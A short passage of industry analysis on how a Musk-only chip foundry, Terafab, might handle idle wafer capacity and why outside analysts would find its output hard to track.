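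A foundry in this position could sell the idle wafer capacity to another customer. Tom's Hardware describes Terafab as a supplier to Musk's companies only, so it would have to buy memory elsewhere, stockpile processor dies or leave machines idle. Stockpiling would keep wafer starts at 100,000 a month and make the site look fully used. SpaceX and Tesla plan to remain customers of TSMC, according to Wccftech, so they could get chips elsewhere if one of Terafab's lines fell behind.

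The usual checks would be difficult to apply once the site was running. As with other integrated makers, there would be no sales between stages to show how much passed from one to the next. If the finished chips went into Tesla's robots and SpaceX's satellites, analysts couldn't work back from chip sales either. They would have to rely on machine deliveries, spending and what the companies chose to disclose, much as they do for Huawei.
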